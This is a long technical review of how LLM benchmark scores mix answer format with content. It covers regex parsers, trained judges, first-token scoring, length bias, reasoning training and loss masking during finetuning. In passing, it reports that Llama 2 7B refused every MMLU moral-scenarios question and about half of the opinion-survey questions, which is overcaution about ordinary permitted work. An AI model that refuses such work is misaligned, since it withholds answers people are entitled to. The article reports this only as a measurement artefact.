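| First only | 5 | 4 | 0 | Format loss: −4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
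| Total | 100 | 54 | 62 | +8 |

Accuracy rises from 54% to 62%, but only one of the eight points comes from items where the program could compare two answers.

The same arithmetic can compare a model before and after task finetuning, with the starting model's reply as the first answer and the finetuned model's as the second. It needs one addition, because finetuning can also remove matching failures. If the starting model writes "Disclosure of information" and the finetuned model writes "Information disclosure", both replies are parseable, so the arithmetic counts the improvement as a gain in content. Scoring both replies with a judge that accepts different wordings would show that the content was right from the start.

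### Apparent self-correction was mostly format

Chen and colleagues applied this method to 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 9B and Gemma 4 12B. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers could not be parsed, the format effect was usually larger than the content effect, with a median difference of 5.5 points. The table gives results for six of the 29 combinations, in percentage points. MMLU tests academic subjects, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and TriviaQA asks for short factual answers.

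| Model and task | Total | Content | Format recovery | Format loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MMLU, prompt inviting a longer review | −1.0 | 0 | +4.0 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, CommonsenseQA | +7.0 | 0 | +7.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

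The 9B model's many apparent corrections on MMLU were mostly cases where it gave no extractable answer the first time and gave one the second time. The 4B model's apparent gain of 10.5 points became a small loss when a differently worded prompt invited it to work through the options again, because longer reviews hit the token limit before reaching an answer. The content of the answers did not change under either prompt wording.

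There were exceptions. Revision improved some answers on TriviaQA, and the smallest models often changed parseable answers, usually for the worse. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, the 2B model's content score fell by 5.3 points.

An unparseable first answer might hide a real change of mind, so the researchers also ran a forced re-extraction test. They kept the original text of both replies, added a short cue such as "Final answer (a single letter):", and used constrained decoding to allow only the option letters or, for GSM8K, the characters of a number. Every answer was then parseable. If the apparent gains came from format, the new total should move towards the content estimate. They measured how far it moved as

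closure = 1 − |new total − content| / |original total − content|

For the 9B model on MMLU, the apparent gain fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points. With a content estimate of about 0.8, the test closed 67% of the gap. The median closure was 71%. The paper gives the number of combinations as 14 in its abstract and eight in its main text, but only six in its results table meet the stated threshold of at least 8% unparseable first answers. Those six do have a median of 71%, with a range from 55% to 85%.

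Chen and colleagues do not treat the test as proof that content stayed fixed, because the added cue is a new prompt and may lead the model to an answer it had not reached before. On MMLU, the content estimate does not explain gains of about five points in the 4B and 9B models. The estimate also excludes items with unparseable answers, which may differ from the rest. The researchers found the pattern in an early batch of results and then changed their rules for including data, without public preregistration.

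They also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Apparent gains ranged from 8.0 to 27.5 points, and the net content effect was zero in all five tests. But 26% to 49% of the items in each test lacked two parseable answers, so the content estimate excludes them.

### Better parsers

Manual checks can make regex scoring much more reliable. For *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), researchers inspected 500 replies from several models and tasks. Their layered parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. Nearly half of the failures contained several contradictory answers, which no better pattern could resolve, and another 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens.

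A parser also has to suit the way models format their answers. Chen and colleagues reused a published prompt that asked for the answer between two "##" marks. Qwen3.5 often uses the same marks for headings, and this overlap contributed to small apparent losses after revision. In the linguistics study, the researchers tuned their parser on problems from earlier olympiads before applying it to the new ones. This is safer than adding rules until a favoured model's score rises on the test.

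When some answers can't be parsed, researchers can test whether those failures change the results. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of models that debate copies of themselves, reports extraction failures in 6.0% of Gemma-4-31B's later answers and 4.7% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. Counting missing answers from newly added models as changed answers lowered the study's main correlation only slightly, from 0.860 to 0.843. However, failures at these rates could easily reverse a comparison between two models a few points apart.

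### Model judges and small trained judges

A model judge is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and labels the reply right or wrong. It can accept descriptive answers that no list of patterns would match. In the 36-model audit, Qwen-3 14B agreed with Nemotron's labels on 98.6% of MMLU replies, compared with 88.1% for regex. The much smaller Qwen-3 0.6B agreed on only 50.2%. Letting the judges reason before giving a label used more compute without improving their accuracy.

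Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore trained a small judge, BERT-as-a-Judge, with 210 million parameters. It is a classifier that outputs a probability of correctness instead of text, so its output needs no parsing. They trained it on about a million replies that Nemotron had labelled. The table shows how often each method agreed with Nemotron, in percent.

| Task type | Regex | Regex, with the trained judge for parse failures | Trained judge alone |
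|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Passages | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

Using the judge only when parsing fails saves computation but recovers little accuracy on passages, because most errors there occur when matching replies to the reference. A developer who wants to save computation would do better to send the judge every reply that doesn't exactly match the reference.

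The trained judge learned from the same source that provided the test labels, so it may have copied some of Nemotron's mistakes. If A is its accuracy against Nemotron and ρ is the rate at which Nemotron agrees with people, and if the two kinds of error are independent, its accuracy against people is

(2ρ − 1)A + 1 − ρ

With A = 0.977 and ρ = 0.975, this gives the judge 95.3% on multiple choice. The same correction lowers regex to 86.9%, so the judge still scores higher. The judge is weaker on hard mathematics. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it agreed with Nemotron on 56.7% of Ministral-3 3B's replies, while regex agreed on 80.0%.

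Other small judges perform well on their own tests. *xVerify* (2025) reports accuracy above 95% for a family of trained judges on familiar and new data. *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduces trained judges and a test set focused on cases where rules or general models often fail. Average accuracy on ordinary replies can look high because most are easy to judge. *VerifyBench* (2025) warns that trained judges may be too tolerant. For the payroll threat, a tolerant judge might accept "The data is unsafe", which is true but could describe several of the six categories.

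### Whether format should count

A reasonable objection to tolerant scoring is that following a required format is also an ability. For software such as the countermeasure lookup, strict accuracy is the relevant measure. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following formats is important, but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge, mathematics or reading.

Their results also show why developers can't simply demand a bare answer to make scoring easier. The models averaged 73.6% on GSM8K when the prompt allowed reasoning before the final line, and 43.1% when it allowed only the final line. On MMLU the difference was much smaller, 62.0% against 59.4%. A strict format can reduce the number of right answers, especially when the task needs several steps, as well as change how a program counts them.

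Reporting format and content separately avoids much of the confusion. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, did this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a test of logical validity, using GPT-4o to extract the chosen options. After finetuning on two other logic tasks, the model's accuracy on this test fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. The share of replies that chose any option had fallen from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those replies was 37.7% before and 35.0% after. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall accuracy:

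0.973 × 0.377 ≈ 0.367 and 0.610 × 0.350 ≈ 0.213

Most of the drop came from replies that never chose an option, but that doesn't prove the model could have answered those questions. Its underlying accuracy after finetuning would be 21.3% if all the missing answers were wrong and about 60% if all were right. Only using another scoring method or making the model choose an option could narrow that range.

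## Probability measurements and comparisons of training stages: why descriptive answers are likely

The probability of an answer's content is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, but strict scoring accepts only one wording. Suppose that, for the payroll threat, replies with the right content have a total probability of 0.90, but the label "Information disclosure" alone has a probability of only 0.05. The table shows one way this could happen, treating each first word as a single token.

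| First token | Total probability | Stops after a bare label | Goes on as a sentence or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "Information" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| "Tampering" | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that begin with it. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, therefore starts with "This" and returns a sentence such as "This is information disclosure, because ...". A strict scorer always marks that reply wrong, while a tolerant one always marks it right. Sampling replies according to their probabilities would instead give 5% strict accuracy and 90% tolerant accuracy.

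The bare label may still be the most probable correct reply. The 0.50 probability of starting with "This" could be spread over thousands of sentences, each with a probability far below the label's 0.05, but greedy decoding never compares complete replies. To get the bare label, a developer has to raise the probability of "Information" above that of "This" and make the model stop after the label, which it does only a quarter of the time in the table.

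The result also depends on which probabilities a researcher compares. Comparing the complete labels again favours "Tampering", at 0.07 against 0.05, but comparing only their first tokens favours "Information", at 0.20 against 0.10. Both comparisons leave out the 0.70 on "This" and "The", the words the model's actual reply would start with.

### Competition between wordings

Holtzman and colleagues studied surface form competition in multiple-choice questions, such as one about a man who wants to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but much of the probability for that idea goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. Their correction divides by how likely the phrase is without the question:

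score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral lead-in)

The lead-in is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity no longer counts against it. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on the easier ARC questions from 73.5% to 63.3%.

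A more direct test gives the explanation weaker support. COPA is a set of questions about causes and effects, such as why a bar closed. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions so that the model scored one fixed sentence after two different openings, which removed the competition between wordings. If that competition had been lowering accuracy, plain probability should have been more accurate on the reversed questions. Across eight model sizes, accuracy rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in one, for an average gain of 0.7 points. The reversed questions read less naturally, which may have hidden a larger effect.

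One example shows the competition more clearly. As reasons for the bar closing, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log probabilities of about −16 and −20, so the first was about 55 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed version, both reasons gave a log probability of about −12.

The competition between wordings does little harm in open-ended generation as long as most of the probability goes to acceptable ones, but it matters when a program accepts only certain strings. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) describes such a task, in which the model must record what a user has asked for in a conversation. Many strings can express the same update and others express no valid update, so the paper applies a version of the correction during generation.

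### Pretrained models rank good responses highly but rarely write them

Pretrained models do not typically fail by giving descriptive answers. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave written instructions to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. When asked for the nth word of a sentence, GPT-2 was right 2.0% of the time, compared with the 6.4% it would have scored by always answering "the". It repeated text from the prompt in 46% of its outputs on this task.

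Efrat and Levy allowed an introduction before the answer and ignored anything written after it, so strict scoring did not cause the failures. They also asked GPT-2 to write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. In a sample of 50 outputs, 94% did not contain three questions answerable from any such paragraph. On similar tasks, the model often continued the source text or added more instructions. It was treating the prompt as a document to extend, though a model this weak might have failed even if it had treated the prompt as a request.

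Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, separated the two possibilities with Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They took an instruction, its real response and a response to some other instruction, and checked which response the model considered more probable:

P(right response | instruction) > P(other response | instruction)

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
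|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

The pretrained models passed this test at least as often as the tuned ones. But when the models generated responses, a model judge preferred the pretrained Llama's response to the tuned model's only 2.4% of the time. Both findings can hold because the test compares only two good responses, and a continuation of the prompt can be more probable than either.

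The test is easy because a response about the wrong topic is usually a poor match. It compares whole responses without adjusting for length, so a short wrong response can score higher than a long correct one. The test shows that pretrained models connect instructions with suitable responses, but it gives little evidence about whether they distinguish tampering from elevation of privilege.

Hewitt and colleagues then trained the pretrained models on 1,030 responses without the instructions, so the models saw what responses look like but not which instruction each one answered. The resulting Llama model won 43.3% of comparisons against the ordinary instruction-tuned model, and OLMo won 43.7%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Some responses begin by restating the instruction, which could have revealed what they were answering, but removing most of these restatements left OLMo's win rate almost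 unchanged, at 43.3%.

Llama 2 may have already seen instruction data in pretraining. But this is less likely to explain the results, because they were similar for OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any such data.

Even hand-written rules brought out some instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the pretrained model's probability for each token w, given the text so far x, by a probability from the rules:

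P(w | x) ∝ P_pretrained(w | x) × P_rules(w | x)

The three rules made the end-of-response token more likely as the reply grew, changed the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and penalized tokens that had already appeared. Together they raised Llama's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Without the rule about ending, the win rate was 10.4%. When the model stops is therefore a large part of the difference between continuing a document and answering a request, and also of the difference between a label with an explanation and a label alone.

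### In instruction-tuned models, the first token and the written answer disagree

Many benchmarks determine a model's choice by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and taking the highest, without generating any text. This works well if the model would have started its reply with a letter, but if it would have started with "Sure", the comparison uses whatever small probabilities are left for the letters.

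*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this choice with the one in the written reply for six instruction-tuned models. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison and added Gemma 7B. Both studies used finetuned classifiers to identify the option chosen in each reply. The table gives their MMLU results for a prompt with the instruction to "only give a single letter".

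| Model | Choices that disagree | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% or 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two studies report different written-reply accuracies for Llama 2 7B. In every row, the written reply was more accurate than the first-token choice, and the gap was largest where the two disagreed most. The written choice was also more stable for Gemma and the two smaller Llama models when the researchers shuffled the options. These models' first-token probabilities were therefore a poor measure of what they could answer.

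The disagreement rate includes more than descriptive answers. Gemma usually wrote "Answer:" before the letter, and the Llama models began with a space. *Look at the Text* therefore also tried later tokens, which made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written replies. Refusals also count as disagreements. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, Llama 2 7B's disagreement rate reached 66.2% and its refusal rate reached 51.4%. It also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject.

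*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025), which describes the pretrained security model behind Foundation-Sec, suggests that instruction tuning changes how models respond to examples. When pretrained models were given five solved questions that ended in "Answer:" and a letter, they almost never broke the pattern. Instruction-tuned models could break it by opening with phrases such as "Sure, here's the answer...", so Kassianik and colleagues tested them without examples. They give no rate for these openings, so the report is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

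A likely explanation is that a pretrained model continues the pattern in the prompt, while a tuned model has also learned how an assistant begins a reply. The prompt then contains two patterns that favor different first tokens.

### Conversational training data

Conversational data is a plausible cause of descriptive answers because it teaches a model to greet the user, restate the question and explain. The first-token studies offer only correlational evidence for this. *My Answer is C* links high disagreement to heavy finetuning on conversational or safety data, but it compares finished Llama and Mistral models, which differ in many other ways. Disagreement also fell from 51.4% to 13.2% between the smallest and largest Llama 2 chat models, so the type of training data can't be the only influence.

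Hewitt and colleagues provide experimental evidence that the style of finetuning data can carry over to unrelated questions. They trained pretrained models on a single kind of response, such as recipes, poems or solutions to school math problems, then gave them general instructions. A model trained on recipes began an answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data. The model trained on math often ended other answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training solutions did. Most of these models otherwise wrote fairly ordinary answers. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a list of moves.

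These experiments changed the training data and kept the pretrained model the same, so the data caused the habits. Conversational data is therefore a plausible cause of openings such as "Sure", but the experiments did not vary the amount of conversational text, so they do not measure its contribution. They also did not count failures to give a bare label.

### Preference for longer answers

Lambert's observation that users often prefer longer answers also holds for some model judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied model judges of medical answers and found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, and 3.00 places better in six-turn conversations. The analysis compared rankings by the same judge of answers to the same question, and accounted for which model wrote each answer. The result is still a correlation, because a longer medical answer may also contain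 more useful information.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school math questions, whose answers can be shortened or extended without becoming wrong. The paper tested reward models, which score responses during preference training. One based on DeBERTa, an older language model, favoured wordier answers, but state-of-the-art reward models sometimes overcorrected and penalized length. Preference training could therefore push a new assistant toward either longer or shorter answers.

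*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives evidence that a preference for length reaches the trained model. It reports an intervention on the source of the preferences, comparing DPO training on GPT-4o's preferences with DPO training on preferences from a simple rule based on model size. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote about 200 characters (roughly two sentences) more per response. The paper considers GPT-4o's bias towards length the likely reason.

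*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports the same tendency across earlier work, in which longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones and both RLHF and DPO make outputs longer. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

These studies measured length or ranking, and none counted how often a model gave a bare label when asked. A model could write longer essays and still return one word on request. There is experimental evidence that preference training makes replies longer, but its role in format failures is inferred from that evidence.

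### Reasoning training

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning training more directly in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. They introduced MathIF, a set of 420 math problems with added requirements such as a ban on commas, a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. A program checks the requirements separately from the solution. The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models on reasoning in several ways. The table gives the percentage of replies that met every requirement.

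| Starting model | Before | Finetuning on reasoning | Finetuning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only | Reinforcement learning with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The finetuning data consisted of about 18,000 correct solutions with long reasoning, written by another model. The format reward was a small bonus for using the markers around the reasoning, not directly for meeting the requirements in the test.

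Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning training weakens instruction following. The evidence is strong only for Qwen2.5 7B, which went from 67 compliant replies to 33 after finetuning, while its average math accuracy rose from 13.6% to 23.1%. For the other three models, training without the format reward reduced the number of compliant replies by between two and nine out of 420. Every change was a decrease, which makes pure chance less likely, but these models gave few compliant replies even before training.

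The researchers also varied the length limit during reinforcement learning for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Before this training, the model met every requirement in 17.1% of replies. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose to 19.1% and math accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and math accuracy rose to 39.8%. Training for longer reasoning seems to have reduced compliance in this model, though the changes in compliance amount to only 8 and 12 replies.

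One possible reason is that long reasoning puts a lot of text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, Fu and colleagues repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning. The share of Qwen3-32B's replies that met all the requirements rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its math accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The improvement fits the distance explanation, but it could also come from the extra emphasis of stating the requirements twice.

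In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed only the prompt, telling each model to reason step by step before answering. This lowered scores on IFEval, a test of simple, checkable instructions, for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Mixtral, the exception, improved from 53.0% to 56.4%. Each model's weights stayed the same, so the prompt caused the differences. This is evidence about the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of training models to reason.

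Li and colleagues also compared models with their reasoning versions and found much smaller gaps. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and DeepSeek-R1 83.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. They note that such pairs may differ in other training, so these comparisons are only correlational.

When the researchers read the replies, they found that reasoning sometimes helped models produce valid JSON and include required quotation marks. It did harm partly because the models added explanations, translations and comments to otherwise acceptable answers. For the payroll threat, reasoning might help a model build the JSON object but also lead it to add a sentence of justification.

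More recent work suggests the effect depends on what the training rewards. *ImpRIF* (2026) trained models to reason about the requirements in complex instructions. Both finetuning and reinforcement learning improved instruction following, and the combination worked best. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026), finetuning on a mixture of data with and without long reasoning made the output format inconsistent, and the model sometimes skipped its reasoning. Compliance rose quickly during later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the paper treats the earlier drop in accuracy as a temporary format problem.

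Models follow instructions about their reasoning less reliably than instructions about their final reply. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested six open reasoning models with requirements such as JSON or a word limit. On average, the models complied in 57.3% of final replies but only 15.6% of reasoning traces. None produced a trace in JSON, while GPT-OSS-120B produced JSON in 75% of the final replies that required it. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, raised Qwen3-32B's compliance in its traces from 13% to 97% by training it on short corrections at the points where it broke an instruction. Its answer accuracy barely changed, from 96% to 95%. A model can therefore reason at length and still follow format instructions closely, at least when training targets both.

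### Ambiguous format instructions

Some descriptive answers come from reasonable readings of a vague prompt. "Select ONE of the listed options" does not specify whether to return the letter, the option's text or a sentence. In preliminary tests for *Look at the Text*, models given such a prompt tended to repeat the option's text, and the researchers had to ask for a single letter to get one.

*My Answer is C* tested the same models on the survey questions with three different instructions: select an option, give only a single letter, or start with a single letter. For five of the six models, first-token and written choices disagreed less often under the strictest wording than under the loosest. Since only the prompt changed, unclear instructions were a cause of the disagreement.

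Showing the format by example worked less well than the strictest wording. When the prompt included a dummy question with the answer "C", the first-token choice and the written answer disagreed more often for five of the six models. Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest wording, while its written answers were spread more evenly. The example had changed the first token more than the written answers.

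Clearer wording also has limits. The MMLU prompt explicitly asked for a single letter, but the two choices still disagreed in more than half of the replies from Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Refusals and fixed openings such as "Answer:" account for part of the disagreement, but those openings also break the instruction.

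## Controlled training experiments: how finetuning teaches the output form

Task finetuning directly trains the first word of a reply and where the reply stops, because every training answer is a label followed by the end-of-response token. Experiments that change one part of the training and keep the rest fixed show how quickly a model learns this format and what else it learns at the same time.

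### Which tokens count

Task finetuning can use the same loss as instruction tuning. To choose which tokens count, developers give each one a weight mₜ:

loss = −Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here the sequence y₁, y₂, … includes both the prompt and the answer. Developers mask the prompt by setting mₜ to 0 for prompt tokens and 1 for answer tokens. For the payroll threat, only "Information disclosure" and the end token count toward the loss. The formula is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and targets that give each correct token a probability of 1.

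Masking the prompt completely is common but may not be ideal when answers are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten weights for prompt tokens, between 0 and 1, in 60 training runs with two 7B Llama models. On data whose answers averaged 15 tokens, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave the best results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. However, the weight changed those scores by less than two points. They found no reliable effect on data with long answers, and they did not measure format compliance.

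The mask matters much more when it hides part of the required form. In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. They computed the loss on the whole solution, on only the answer part, or on the whole solution first and the answer part afterwards. A model judge graded the answers. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, in percent.

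| Tokens that counted | Qwen2.5 7B: format, accuracy | SmolLM3 3B: format, accuracy | Qwen3 8B: format, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 96.0, 67.0 | 95.6, 55.7 | 97.2, 73.0 |
| Answer part only | 0, 71.8 | 6.8, 62.8 | 75.1, 70.9 |
| Whole solution, then answer part | 96.3, 73.7 | 90.8, 61.1 | 99.6, 77.9 |

When the training loss counted only the answer part of each solution, Qwen2.5 never produced the required layout, although the training prompt described it and every training solution contained it. The loss did not train the model to write the reasoning tags. Its answers were still more accurate than after ordinary finetuning, so a scorer that required the layout would have wrongly ranked this version as the less accurate one.

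### Why the form comes first

The model gives every token v a raw score zᵥ and converts the scores into probabilities pᵥ. At a single position, the derivative of the loss is

∂loss/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − 1 for the correct token, and pᵥ for every other token

Training lowers the score of every wrong token in proportion to that token's probability and raises the correct token's score by the sum of those decreases.

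Suppose we have six training threats, one per STRIDE category. For each threat, the model starts its answer with "This" with probability 0.50, "The" with probability 0.20, and each of the six labels with probability 0.05. As before, the first word of a label counts as one token.

| First token | Push when it is correct | Push when it is wrong | Average over the six threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This" | Never correct | −0.50 | −0.50 |
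| "The" | Never correct | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Each label | +0.95 (one threat) | −0.05 (five threats) | +0.12 |

Every example pushes "This" down by the same amount and the six labels up by a combined 0.70, whichever label is correct. Once the model always starts with a label and gives each one a probability of 1/6, the tampering threat pushes "Tampering" up by 5/6 and each of the other five threats pushes it down by 1/6, for a total of zero.

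The model can still learn from pushes that cancel out, because the effect of each push on the weights depends on the prompt. In the last layer, a token's score is the product of a row of weights and a vector h that represents the text so far. The update to the row is the sum, over the examples, of each push multiplied by its h. Each h is the sum of a part c that all six prompts share, since they have the same instruction and list of labels, and a part s that depends on the threat. For "This", the shared parts add up to −0.50 × 6c = −3c. For "Tampering", once the model has learned the form, the shared parts cancel out and only the threat-specific parts are left. The model can therefore learn the form from whatever the prompts have in common, but to learn the content it has to find features that distinguish tampering from the other five categories.

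*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes a general version of this argument. Similar examples have similar gradients (the directions in which they push the weights), so training favours changes that help many examples at once. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measures how much the gradients agree by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients. The ratio is 1 if all examples push in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out. For the pushes on the scores above, it falls from 0.31 at the start to 0 once the model has learned the form. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that the intuition holds only at the very beginning of training, because a few difficult examples later dominate the gradient. This limitation matters little here because the model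 learns the form at the beginning.

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) studied how finetuning teaches the output form, using mT5, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters. The task was to answer "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the gradients for the same inputs with the real answers and with randomly shuffled answers, which kept the form but destroyed the link between question and answer. At the first step, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 1 in the weights they examined. After 400 steps of ordinary finetuning, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

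At the start, then, correct answers taught the model almost nothing beyond what random answers would have. With six equally common labels, a model trained on shuffled answers could do no better than give each label a probability of 1/6 and stop. All of its outputs would follow the required format, but only about 17% would be correct.

### Learning to stop

In the earlier payroll example, the model started with "Information" with probability 0.20 and stopped after the label with probability 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss for this example is

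−ln 0.20 − ln 0.25 = 1.61 + 1.39 = 3.00

Nearly half of it comes from the end token. The table shows made-up results of training with and without that token in the loss. In the two middle columns, "Information" stays about twice as likely as "Tampering", as it was before training.

| Probability | Before | Form learned, end token masked | Form learned | Form and choice of label learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
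| First token "This" or "The" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First token "Information" | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| First token "Tampering" | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Stopping after "Information disclosure" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Bare correct label | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Loss on label and end token | 3.00 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

If the end token doesn't count toward the training loss, the model usually starts with the right label but goes on to explain it three times out of four. Counting the end token teaches the model to stop after the label, so the explanation disappears along with the descriptive opening.

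The results in the last column don't require any new knowledge about the threat. Before training, the model already assigned a total probability of 0.90 to replies with the right content, most of it to replies written as sentences. Finetuning only has to connect that knowledge to the label.

A training fault at Baidu shows how much the end token can matter. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that improved on nearly every benchmark during continued pretraining but fell from roughly 47 to 25.14 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The researchers found that the training software had masked the loss on the end token. When they restored that loss and trained on the same data, the model scored 66.44. This was continued pretraining rather than task finetuning, but the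 end token enters the loss in the same way in both.

Some researchers mask the end token on purpose. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), models learn to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter, and the loss covers only that letter. This is reasonable if the scorer checks only the letter, but a model trained this way could still add an explanation after it, which matters in software that uses the whole reply.

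### Kung and Peng's experiments

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested how much of the benchmark gain from instruction tuning comes from learning form, which can't be inferred from how quickly models learn it. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a task definition, one or two solved examples and a new input.

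In one experiment, researchers removed everything from the task definitions except the output space. For instance, a full definition told the model to choose which of two sentences made a short story incoherent. The stripped version read only "Label: 1. Label: 2." For free-text tasks, they removed the entire definition. Models trained and tested with stripped definitions scored almost the same as models given full definitions, in exact match on classification tasks and word overlap on free-text tasks.

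In another experiment, the solved examples in the training prompts had wrong answers of the right kind. This made almost no difference when the model had up to 50 training instances per task. With 200, correct examples gave a slight advantage. However, wrong examples in the test prompts lowered scores, especially on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the right answer is "bottle".

Neither experiment removed all information about the task. The prompts with stripped definitions still included two correct examples, and the prompts with wrong examples still included the full definition. The answers the model was trained to produce were also correct in both experiments. The results therefore show that the model didn't need the full definition or correct examples when it had the other, which is weaker than showing that it learned only the form.

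Kung and Peng provide more direct evidence through a comparison with guessing. Their guesser picked at random from the permitted labels for each classification task. They also ran two instruction-tuned models, T0 and TK-Instruct, with decoding constrained to those labels. TK-Instruct is T5 trained on these tasks, here with ten examples per task.

| Model | Replies that were a permitted label | Exact match | Exact match with constrained decoding |
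|---|---|---|---|
| T5 before instruction tuning | 27% | 12.78% | Not reported |
| T5, one example per task | 97% | 43% | Not reported |
| Random guesser | 100% | 42.6% | Not applicable |
| TK-Instruct | 96.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.03% | 51.31% |

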